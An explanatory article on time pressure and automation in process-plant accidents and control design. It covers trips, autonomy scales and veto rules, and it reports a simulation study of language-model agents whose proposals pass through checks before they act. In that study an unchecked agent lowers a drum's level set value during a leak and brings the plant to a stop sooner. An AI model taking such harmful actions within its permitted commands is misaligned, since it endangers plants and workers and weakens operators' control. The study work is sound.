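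The light over the relief valve's controls reinforced the operators' mistake. It showed whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, and no instrument measured the valve's actual position. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but operators were used to high readings there because a valve had been leaking for some time. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were behind the main panels. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them eventually fell more than two and a half hours behind.

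In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 120 cubic metres of water, more than a third of its coolant. The core began to overheat after the operators switched off the last main pumps. Until about then, they could have prevented serious damage by closing the block valve or restoring full injection. The commission concluded that either step, taken early, would have limited the accident to a minor inconvenience. At 142 minutes, a supervisor who had just come in apparently suggested closing the block valve.

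### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire in its crude oil unit. Staff shut down much of the site but kept trying to run the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to HSE's 1997 investigation report, 26 people suffered minor injuries.

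A valve at the outlet of a distillation column had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave, so the column filled and its relief valves discharged into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A drum in that system is supposed to catch any liquid. The company had changed how the drum emptied without assessing the consequences, and it could no longer drain fast enough. Liquid overflowed into a corroded outlet pipe, which broke.

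Each display covered only part of the process, and HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* criticises the graphics for not giving operators the necessary overview. An operator who looked only at the valve's indicated position had no reason to suspect the valve, but comparing the flow into the column with the flow out would have shown that the column was filling. The operators instead treated the high pressures and levels as separate problems and tried to restore normal running.

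In the last 10.7 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. The professionals in the Louisiana State University experiment took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate they faced. At that pace, two operators doing nothing else would have dealt with about 68 of the 275.

This alarm flood, the best-known fact about Milford Haven, came at the end of the five hours. For most of that time, the operators could have prevented the explosion by stopping the feed, even without finding the stuck valve. HSE lists among the main failings that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Better alarms in the last 11 minutes might have helped somebody notice the overfull drum, but a display showing the imbalance in the column would have given the operators much longer to act.

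### BP-Husky Toledo, 2022

Two brothers, an operator and a trainee, died in a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), traces the accident back nearly 24 hours, to a level gauge on a drum. The drum collects naphtha, a light flammable liquid, from the top of the crude oil tower.

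Water settles at the bottom of this drum. During a recent maintenance shutdown, staff had replaced the water-level gauge. At the level where water spills into the naphtha outlet, the old gauge read 100% but the new one read 69%, and nobody told the operators. On the evening of 19 September, the reading rose to 69% and stopped there because the water was spilling over. The extra liquid raised the pressure in a row of heat exchangers downstream, and by 7:13 the next morning a relief valve was opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook.

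Operators beside the pipes saw the danger well before the control room accepted it. At 7:48 they asked to bypass the affected exchanger. The coordinator agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started a minute earlier and the operators could no longer reach the bypass valve. The pipe broke at 8:12. The operators sprayed the escaping naphtha with water, which probably kept it from catching fire, and shut down the hydrotreater, the unit that normally processes it.

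The crude oil unit kept running with only one outlet left for its naphtha. During the day shift, the tower's pressure exceeded its lowest relief valve setting 11 times. In the afternoon, managers discussed shutting the unit down or circulating oil through it without fresh feed, but decided against both for the time being. One of them wrote an email summarising the discussion but never sent it. The night coordinator later told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that" and had no technical guidance.

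| Time | What the plant did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56 p.m. | The tower's feed became much heavier | Began cutting off all light crude, to make less naphtha |
| 5:39 | The naphtha drum passed its high-level alarms | |
| 5:41 | The drum reached 89% | Opened a valve to send naphtha to the idle gas plant |
| 5:53 | A tower in the gas plant reached its high-level alarms | |
| 6:06 | The tower was still filling | Shelved those alarms |
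| 6:09 | The tower overflowed into the fuel gas drum | |
| 6:16 | The fuel gas drum was full to the top of its gauge | Radioed colleagues outside to check it |
| 6:20 | Naphtha reached a furnace, which gave off black smoke | Drained the drum |
| 6:27 | More furnaces were at risk | Ordered the refinery to shut down |
| 6:46 | Naphtha vapour ignited | |
| 7:04 | | Closed the valve to the gas plant |

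The plan to store naphtha in the gas plant was reasonable given what the operators knew, since a drum beyond the gas plant was only 36% full. But the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the gas plant's tower, and the night shift did not know. An open bypass, normally used for gas, led from the tower to the fuel gas drum. That drum supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers, so the operators had unknowingly given the naphtha a path to the furnaces.

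One gauge then showed the fuel gas drum full, but another levelled off at 67%. The second gauge inferred the level from the weight of the liquid, and staff had calibrated it for a mixture of water and amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulfide. Naphtha weighs only about two thirds as much, so the gauge read about two thirds when it was full of naphtha. When the workers outside opened a drain on the gauge itself, the reading fell to zero and made the drum seem empty. They probably thought the liquid was the usual amine and water, as their colleagues did. The brothers eventually removed a cover from a valve on the side of the drum and let the liquid out onto the ground.

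Draining could not reliably have solved the problem. The closed drain to the flare system could carry about 9,800 barrels a day and the sewer drain another 15,600, for a total of 25,400. The flow into the gas plant was above the 18,700 barrels a day that its meter could show, and the company later estimated that the valve could pass 30,000. Closing that valve would have stopped the flow. The operators had 28 minutes to do so before the naphtha reached the fuel gas drum and 39 minutes before it reached a furnace. They had only ten minutes from the fuel gas drum's own alarm.

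The console received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours around the accident, an average of 52 every ten minutes. Fifty-five arrived between the fuel gas drum's first alarm and the radio call. One operator recalled "feeling very overwhelmed." CSB concludes that the flood of alarms delayed responses and that operators with fewer alarms might have found the source of the liquid. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes strongly supports this conclusion. It was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking. It sounded 22 times in one minute, and investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

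Even with fewer alarms, the night shift would not have known about the closed valve or the unsent email. One operator considered the situation a "normal upset" and thought the crew could handle it. At 6:06, an operator shelved the tower's high-level alarms, which were the most direct warning of the overflow. The operator may have expected those alarms because naphtha was being stored in the tower.

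Monthly averages had given little warning of an alarm flood like this. In the first three months of 2022, the console was in flood at most 1.3% of the time. CSB reports that the refinery now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, and tracks consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

A disturbance in a power network can spread across a country in seconds. The blackout of 28 April 2025 left more than 50 million people without electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate, led by two from unaffected countries. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout the first event of its kind and attributes it to many interacting factors.

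The network failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends on the balance of reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy. A surplus raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the network. Long power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded but produce it when lightly loaded, so reducing the flow on a line tends to raise the voltage.

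| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | The voltage began to vary significantly |
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage oscillated |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | They oscillated again, across the European network |
| The next ten minutes | Operators' measures damped the oscillations, and the voltage rose |
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
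| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

Until about 12:32, people were controlling events by hand. After the oscillations, operators reduced exports to France and connected more lines in southern Spain, according to *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, published by the German technology site heise online. These agreed measures worked. They also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range at that stage.

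The operators had disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) states that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand and could not connect the rest in time.

Operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied, reports the trade publication pv magazine. The network relied on conventional power stations to absorb reactive power, but several absorbed less than the rules required. Operators could see the voltage rising without knowing how little control they had left. Bialek (2026), in a Cambridge presentation, stresses that the rise was not unexpected.

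From 12:32:57, events moved too fast for any human to respond in time. Many of the generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Some disconnected because their protection settings were unsuitable. Only 24 seconds passed between the loss in Granada and the separation from France and Morocco. In the drills that Bridges and colleagues reported, the fastest average response to a single known alarm took more than five times as long.

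Automatic action did not save the network either. ENTSO-E found that the emergency systems in both countries disconnected customers as designed, but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which can push the voltage higher. The transformers that automatically adjust voltage were too slow to help. Bialek notes that they wait before acting, to avoid unnecessary operation.

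Experts disagree about how much the unused shunt reactors mattered. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that its equipment worked correctly and that reactors are not a suitable replacement for the continuous control that generators should have provided. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this conclusion, but the technical point is sound, because a reactor is either on or off and cannot follow a changing voltage. The expert panel nevertheless found that connecting reactors had helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32. Its recommendations also covered activating such equipment automatically, according to the energy news site Enlit. Reactors that switched on automatically a few minutes earlier might have prevented the first disconnections, but the published summaries do not establish that they would have.

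### How much slower would the plant have had to be?

| Event | Time available | Main mechanism | Would faster automatic action have helped? | Would better understanding have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | About 100 minutes from the stuck valve | Misleading light and water level | Little, since operators overrode the action that worked | Yes, decisively |
| Milford Haven | Up to five hours from the storm | Stuck valve shown as open, with no overview | Probably, by stopping the feed to a full column | Yes, for most of that time |
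| Toledo | 39 minutes from opening the valve to the first furnace | Unknown flow path, during an alarm flood | Yes, by closing the valve when the tower filled | Yes |
| Spain and Portugal | About 11 minutes after the oscillations, then 24 seconds | Disconnections that raised the voltage further | Yes, if designed for high voltage | Only before the cascade |

To test the claim about speed, we can estimate how much slower each event would have had to be for the operators' actual response to come in time. At Three Mile Island, they closed the block valve after 142 minutes but needed to close it within about 100, so the core might have survived if events had taken about 1.4 times as long. At Toledo, they closed the valve to the gas plant after 83 minutes, but naphtha reached a furnace after 39, so events would have had to take more than twice as long. At Milford Haven, five hours were not enough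 for the operators, and nothing suggests that a sixth would have helped.

These ratios are rough. A slower plant would also have given its warnings later, and the Toledo operators may have found the source of the naphtha only because the fire made them look again. Still, the ratios show that extra time helps if somebody uses it to correct a mistaken belief, as the newly arrived supervisor apparently did at Three Mile Island. Even a lot of extra time may not help operators who keep acting on the same mistake.

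The Iberian cascade moved so fast that even operators who understood it perfectly at 12:33:00 could not have stopped it. In the three plant accidents, the operators had enough time to take the necessary action, which was to close a valve, leave pumps running or stop a feed, but they did not know they needed to. Diagnosis took up nearly all of their response time.

Speed and misunderstanding also affect each other. The rapid start of the Three Mile Island accident probably made the leak harder to diagnose, because the steam generators boiled dry within two minutes of the valve sticking and the operators had to deal with both problems at once. At Toledo, operators took about two minutes to decide to open the valve, while the naphtha drum was filling quickly and could have shut down a compressor. A slow accident can therefore include several short deadlines, and a decision made to meet one can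 cause the next problem.

The final rush was mostly caused by what happened in the slower hours before it. Staff at Milford Haven kept the unit running, managers at Toledo left the crude unit on, and much of the Spanish network's reactor capacity was disconnected when the last minute began. The length of the events also caused problems. At Toledo, a shift change removed the people who knew about the closed valve. At Three Mile Island, someone who arrived later helped, probably because he had not spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut.

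### The rescues that accident reports leave out

Investigators studied these four events because they ended badly, so the reports cannot show how often operators fail.

Suppose a company has 1,000 serious upsets, half of them with an alarm flood. Operators fail to control 2% of the upsets with a flood and 1% of the others, which makes ten accidents with a flood and five without. Floods have doubled the risk, and they appear in two thirds of the accident reports. But if two thirds of all upsets involved a flood and floods made no difference, they would also appear in two thirds of the reports. An investigator cannot distinguish the two cases from the accident reports alone. The reports also leave out the 985 upsets that operators controlled in the first case.

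Operators at Toledo recovered from almost the same situation in November 2019, when a boiler failed during a cold spell and the refinery lost steam. The naphtha drum filled because its only available pump ran on steam, and an operator opened the same valve to the gas plant. Naphtha overflowed through the bypass into the fuel gas drum, as it did in the accident. Operators drained that drum to the flare system and sewer rather than onto the ground, changed the crude oil to make less naphtha, and cut off the flow to the gas plant before any naphtha reached the furnaces.

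The 2019 and 2022 events are worth comparing because the liquid took the same route and the same safeguard was missing. The operators in 2019 succeeded by stopping the source of the liquid as well as draining the drum, which supports the view that understanding where the liquid came from was decisive in 2022. But the 2019 operators also had the important advantage of extra time, since the valve at the bottom of the gas plant's tower was open and the tower filled more slowly. One success and one failure are not enough to separate the effects of understanding the source and having more time.

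In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio power station with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators also cut back the emergency injection when the pressuriser level rose, but they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9% power, so they had much more room for error. The Kemeny commission found that an engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, and that the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

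Companies can easily treat a rescue as proof that their safeguards work. After the 2019 overflow, the refinery's investigators recommended only measures to keep another part of the gas plant from getting too cold, and nothing to keep naphtha out of the fuel gas drum. A team that reviewed the gas plant's hazards three months later did not consider the overflow, because the fuel gas drum belonged to a different unit's review. The details of the rescue became public only because the CSB investigated the deaths that followed.

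## Deciding what to automate when time is short

In three of the four accidents, operators had enough time but misunderstood the plant. In the Iberian blackout, nobody could have responded during the last 24 seconds. Automatic action can help with both problems, but it is the only remedy when people have too little time to respond. A company therefore has to decide for each fault whether a person, a machine or both should respond.

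### A rule based on time and consequence

Even when an operator has time to respond to a fault, the consequence may be severe enough to require a more reliable response. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten years and could cause a fatal explosion, and the company wants to limit such explosions to one in 10,000 years. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. An operator with ample time fails about one time in ten, which reduces the risk by a factor of 10, so an automatic trip has to provide the remaining factor of 100.

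If the operator has only two minutes to respond, 84% of responses come too late in the invented distribution, where the median response time is four minutes. The operator then reduces the risk by a factor of about 1.2, so the trip must provide nearly all the risk reduction. If the fault would only spoil a batch, and the company can accept that once in 100 years, an operator with ample time is enough protection.

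| Time available to the operator | Who should respond | If failure would be severe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes or more | An operator | Add a trip |
| About 5 to 30 minutes | An operator, backed by a trip | Make the trip reliable enough without the operator |
| Seconds, or a few minutes | Automatic action alone | Add a second independent trip, or change the process |

The boundaries come from the minimum response times that regulators and consultants use, so they are as debatable as those times. For existing nuclear plants that rely on people to act in less than 30 minutes, ONR expects the company to show why automatic action is not reasonably practicable.

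Bainbridge also considers how hard it is to stop the process. She recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Operators can shut the process down manually if it can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that the company should not build the process. The explosives company in Etchells's account came close to that point before it switched to a smaller evaporator.

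Between these cases, operators can sometimes gain time by using a response they have practised until it is automatic. Bainbridge says this requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the possible failures to cover every category. Operators can also share the work with the control system. Suppose that isolating a unit takes 12 valve movements of 20 seconds each, and the operator has two minutes left after the diagnosis. The operator can make only six, so the control system has to make the other six.

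### Three faults

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated an acetone plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and recorded how long it kept running after various faults if nobody acted. In one slow fault, the valve that releases hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost most of its capacity. The plant ran for another 168 minutes before it tripped on a high liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column, some distance from the faulty valve. An operator has ample time in this case, and needs it to connect the liquid level to the valve.

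A much faster fault was the failure of the reflux pump, which returns condensed liquid to the top of the column. It stopped the plant in just under seven minutes. In the invented distribution, about 22% of responses would miss that deadline, so under the rule, an operator would respond, backed by a trip. But the correct response is almost always to start the standby pump. It would be better to start that pump automatically and leave the operator to handle the rarer case in which it fails to start.

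In the third fault, the oil pump that feeds the furnace fitted with the low-flow alarm suddenly stops, and only the trip can act in time. Afterwards, operators have to check that the fuel valves closed and find out why the pump stopped.

The operator of the same furnace has ten minutes to act when a filter clogs slowly. One piece of equipment can need both kinds of response, so a company has to apply the rule to each fault separately.

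### How trips work

A trip has a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve or switch that acts. To be independent of normal control, it needs its own set of all three. Suppose a level controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and a stuck sensor causes half of those failures. A fully separate trip that fails on one demand in 100 would reduce the overflow rate to once in 1,000 years. If the trip shares the controller's sensor, every stuck sensor disables both, and the tank overflows about once in 20 years.

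Designers often duplicate the sensors for trips, but they must choose how many have to agree to trigger a trip. The next table assumes that each sensor has a 2% chance of having failed unnoticed when the plant needs it and gives a false high reading once in ten years. It also assumes that staff correct a false reading within a day and that the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to act when needed | False trips |
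|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2% | One in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.04% | One in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 4% | One in about 18,000 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.12% | One in about 6,000 years |

Three sensors with a two-vote rule perform well on both measures. However, the very long intervals are unrealistic because one technician could miscalibrate all three sensors in the same way. The calculation also covers only the sensors. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, a trip can signal the hydrogen valve to open fully, but the damaged valve cannot release enough gas.

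After a trip, the equipment normally stays shut down until someone resets it. The reading must first return well inside the limit, which keeps the equipment from repeatedly stopping and restarting.

ONR's principle that operators can start a safety action but not cancel a correct one amounts to a lockout. It applies during the first 30 minutes, for as long as a protection signal requires the safety system to run. At Three Mile Island, such a lockout would have stopped operators from throttling the emergency injection while the signal lasted.

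Deciding what counts as a correct action is difficult. If a faulty sensor triggers the safety system, a lockout prevents operators from correcting the error. The three-sensor arrangement makes this less likely. Where operators are expected to support a safety system early on, ONR also asks for a clear, direct indication that the system has received a demand and whether it has worked.

### The costs of stopping automatically

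Each false trip interrupts production and forces the plant through a shutdown and a start-up, when operators have more to do. Vyas and Mercangöz assume, for illustration, that each stop at a small plant costs $20,000, including $15,000 for restarting. A cost like that shows why managers may resent false trips.

Staff may respond by bypassing the trip. They may also bypass it for legitimate reasons, such as testing a sensor while the plant runs. Suppose a trip fails on 1% of demands, and staff bypass it for a week each year. The bypass makes it unavailable for another 1.9% of the time, which nearly triples the chance that it fails when needed. A company can limit this risk by making bypasses expire automatically, displaying them to every shift and assigning someone to watch the reading during the bypass.

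Some processes also can't be made safe simply by switching them off. A nuclear reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and disconnecting customers from the Iberian network could further raise the high voltage that was causing the collapse. A chemical reactor may need a staged response. In the simulated acetone plant, the first high-pressure trip stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running, because the reaction absorbs heat. A second trip, at a higher pressure, restricts the feed and stops the plant. For each fault, designers have to establish which state is safe and whether the equipment can still reach it.

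### Levels of autonomy

Trips handle known dangers at fixed limits. Companies increasingly want automation to handle less predictable events too, and have adopted scales to describe how much it may do. *The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) proposed six levels for industry, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Gamer works at ABB, a Swiss-Swedish manufacturer of control systems, and *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (Isaksson, 2019) gives ABB's version for control rooms. Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German government and industry network, uses a similar scale, which is reproduced in ZVEI's *Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Automation* (2021).

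| Level | People's role, Plattform Industrie 4.0 | Control room, ABB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full control without assistance | Everything is manual |
| 1 | Make all decisions, with help on some functions | Loops run automatically in steady operation |
| 2 | Keep full responsibility and set some of the goals | The system assists with start-up and shutdown, and advises on faults |
| 3 | Confirm the system's solutions and act as a fallback | The system starts and stops the plant on request and corrects known deviations |
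| 4 | Supervise, and can step in during emergencies | The system corrects and avoids faults by itself in certain situations |
| 5 | Need not be present | The system handles all situations without supervision |

A single automation level for a whole plant would hide a lot of variation within it. Isaksson uses separate scales for the control room, for field work and maintenance, and for production planning, so a plant could be at level 4 on one and level 1 on another. He also notes that a process plant has dozens to hundreds of set values, while driving involves only a few, such as speed and lane position. Operators cannot easily move between plants, whereas most drivers can drive any car.

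Level 3 is less cautious than it looks, because the system corrects known deviations and leaves operators the unknown ones, which are the rare faults that Bainbridge warned about.

Graded autonomy is more useful when a company sets the software's authority task by task. The company might let software start a standby pump or cut the feed by 10% without asking, require approval for larger cuts, and forbid it to reset a trip. The limits can also depend on the plant's state. One of the checking systems that Vyas and Mercangöz tested lets AI agents change set values during normal running and upsets, but not after the plant has tripped.

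In *Autonomous systems*, Isaksson and Gamer describe a one-button start-up that ABB supplied for Aasta Hansteen, a gas field off Norway. The one-button start-up saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to ten hours. The software encodes what ABB and the energy company Equinor had learned over many years of running platforms, so it automates familiar work. Operators will get less practice at that work, and they may need that practice if the sequence stops halfway.

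### Automation that changes its own role

Authority over a task can also shift between the operator and the system from minute to minute. Adaptive automation takes over tasks and hands them back automatically, while adaptable automation leaves that decision to the operator. An adaptive system might take over routine alarms when an operator is overloaded and return them when the shift is quiet.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared both kinds of system against fixed automation or manual control. The results are in standard deviations, which make different tests comparable.

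| Measure | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An improvement of 0.30 means the average person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of people without it, which is a modest gain. The safety measure mostly reflects awareness and recovery in experiments, because researchers could rarely measure accidents. The comparison also combines fixed automation with manual control, so it is hard to tell how much an already automated plant would gain.

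Johnson found the largest gains when systems switched in response to the person's state, such as high workload, and the smallest and least consistent gains when they switched in response to falling performance. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, switching based on performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Such switching also tends to come late, because someone has to make mistakes first.

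In a plant, adaptive automation must also use the time left as a trigger. Otherwise, a system that hands back control because the operator seems underused could do so six minutes before a trip. Before handing over, it should check that the operator has enough time to understand the situation. Adaptive automation might also preserve skills by giving operators regular practice, but none of the 35 studies measured long-term retention. Of the two that tested manual performance afterwards, one found no difference and the other suggested a slight decline.

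### Approval or veto

A system that proposes an action can wait for approval or go ahead unless someone objects. The ten-level scale of 1978, which Isaksson reproduces, puts approval at level 5 and a time-limited veto at level 6. If the operator does not answer, the system acts at level 6 but not at level 5.

A veto gives the operator real control only if they can notice the proposal, judge it and object before time runs out. The chances below assume an invented median response time of four minutes.

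| Time allowed for a veto | Operators who can answer in time |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.1% |
| 1 minute | 2% |
| 2 minutes | 16% |
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 90% |

To veto a wrong proposal, operators must recognise that it is wrong as well as answer in time. Only 26% of the students with the diagnostic aid avoided ordering the wrong repair. If operators did no better, giving them five minutes to veto would stop about 16% of wrong actions, and giving them one minute would stop fewer than 1%, yet they would still be formally responsible for the decisions.

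Requiring approval has the opposite weakness, because a late answer blocks an action even when it is right. Suppose a system proposes 100 actions, of which 95 are right, and gives the operator five minutes to answer each. Suppose also that operators who answer in time always judge correctly. About 37% of the answers come too late. Under approval, the plant misses about 35 of the right actions and carries out no wrong ones. Under a veto, it carries out all the right actions and about two of the five wrong ones.

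Approval is then the better choice only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed right one. That ratio is 95 ÷ 5, whatever the deadline. But the operator matters less as the deadline shortens. With a 30-second deadline, the approval system almost never acts, and the veto system acts as it would without an operator.

Designers can often avoid the choice by letting the system take a small, reversible step first. If a drum is overfilling, the software could immediately cut the feed to slow the rise, then ask the operator whether to take more drastic steps. This gives the operator more time to think, and a false alarm reduces production only slightly.

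### Language-model agents in a simulated plant

Designers cannot write a trip or a fixed sequence for every fault. Large language models, which can read procedures, alarms and equipment lists, might handle some of the faults that remain. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) propose using them as planners above the normal controllers in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. The model suggests an action, and separate software checks it before it is carried out. If the software repeatedly rejects the model's suggestions, a conventional safety fallback takes over. Vyas and colleagues consider language models unsuitable where a process needs a reaction within milliseconds, or where ordinary rules already cover the faults.

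Vyas and Mercangöz tested this approach in OperAItor, published in November 2026. Their simulated plant produces about four tonnes of acetone an hour and has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 trips. Six of the trips stop the whole plant. The trips use the true state of the simulated process, so a faulty sensor can make the controllers respond wrongly but cannot affect the trips. The agents cannot change or bypass the trips.

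The system first compares 34 process readings and the eight controller outputs with their usual pattern. Including the outputs helps it detect faults that a controller is masking by compensating more than usual. Other software ranks the possible causes and looks up the affected equipment in a plant database. A language model then proposes up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed.

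The researchers compared five ways of checking these proposals. The simplest accepted any command the plant could carry out. Another used the same language model to evaluate the proposal. A third simulated the next 30 minutes, and a fourth applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure. The fifth combined the rules with a simulation. They tested each method on 20 scenarios with one to three faults.

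Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows the stops when agents made decisions in response to new events.

| Language model | No further check | Second opinion from the model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

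The agents clearly helped, but most of the checks added little for the three stronger models. With only one run per scenario, a difference of one or two stops could be chance. The rules helped the weakest model most, perhaps because having to fill in a structured record helped it choose a useful command. In separate runs, GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes while a fault lasted. It stopped the plant nine times without a further check and five times with either the rules or the simulation, so checks may matter more when an agent intervenes repeatedly.

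The trips have to stay in place because an agent can make a fault worse using only commands it is authorized to give. In one scenario, an unchecked agent did this by lowering the set value for the level in a leaking drum, which drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped after about 13 minutes instead of 36. In four other scenarios, the condenser had lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions tested could keep the plant within its limits. An orderly shutdown may be the best response in those cases.

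The results are weak evidence about emergencies in which the plant keeps running, because the researchers paused it while the agents decided. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano without further checks to 405 seconds for Mistral with the simulation. The failed reflux pump stops the plant in about 414 seconds, so the slowest system would have had about nine seconds left to detect the fault and restore the flow.

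The comparison with an unattended plant also favors the agents. Trained operators would have prevented some of the 18 stops, and a simple automatic changeover could have handled the four single pump failures. Vyas and Mercangöz estimate that checked agents using the three stronger models saved $209,000 to $265,000 over the 20 scenarios, but most of that comes from the assumption that each stop costs $20,000. The simulation used to check proposals was an exact copy of the plant, which no real company has. All four models are small, so more capable ones might do better, although a larger model, GPT-5 mini, still made some of the same mistakes in a supplementary test.

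### AI in working plants

In some plants, AI only advises. Evonik reported in November 2026 that its Oxeno business uses such a system at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Operators see recommended settings on a dashboard and make the final decision. The company says the first applications cut steam use per tonne by about 6%. Efficiency advice is a low-stakes use of AI because an operator who ignores it usually wastes only some energy.

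In June, Honeywell, an American control system manufacturer, announced a live proof of concept of its Experion Cognition system at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026). According to Honeywell, AI agents detect abnormal situations early and make recommendations and automated decisions on the operator's behalf. The company says the system could significantly increase efficiency, and Borouge plans further work before deciding how widely to use it.

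Honeywell also expects the system to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced operators run plants as a veteran would. That could ease the shortage of skilled staff. But if a fault occurs that the agents cannot handle, a less experienced person responsible for more equipment will have to take over.

Reinforcement learning, in which software improves a control strategy by trial and error, has already run part of a working plant. In early 2022, software from the Japanese manufacturer Yokogawa controlled a distillation process at a JSR chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. It directly controlled valves that operators had been adjusting by hand. The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the software in 2023.

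A trial of that length shows that the method works in ordinary conditions, but not that failures are rare. Even if nothing went wrong in 35 days, the true average could be as bad as one failure every 12 days, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a year without failures, it could still be one every four months. A plant therefore needs trips and a tested way back to conventional control, however well the first months go.

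### What official rules ask of people

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies issued non-binding principles for using AI in industrial control. The agencies call for human oversight and for a safe fallback if the AI fails. They advise against leaving safety decisions to language models and warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

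Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but would not necessarily include a refinery's optimiser.

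These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" changes moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to reach a decision. A company could install a stop button and train its operators, yet use an AI system that acts within 30 seconds. Stopping the AI also does not stop the chemical reaction, so the button is useful only if a conventional controller or a trip can take over. To show that oversight is effective, a company would have to compare its operators' measured response times with the time available.

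### Who answers for an automatic decision?

Supporters of more autonomy can point out that the operator is often the least reliable safeguard; a good automatic trip fails far less often. Isaksson and Gamer add that autonomy can keep staff out of dangerous places and make better use of scarce skills. Bainbridge herself sees no point in having a computer instruct an operator who only passes the instruction on, since the computer could operate the equipment directly.

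The opposing view is that companies keep operators responsible for the computer's decisions after removing their means of judging them. Bainbridge argues that if people must monitor these decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the reasoning went wrong. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

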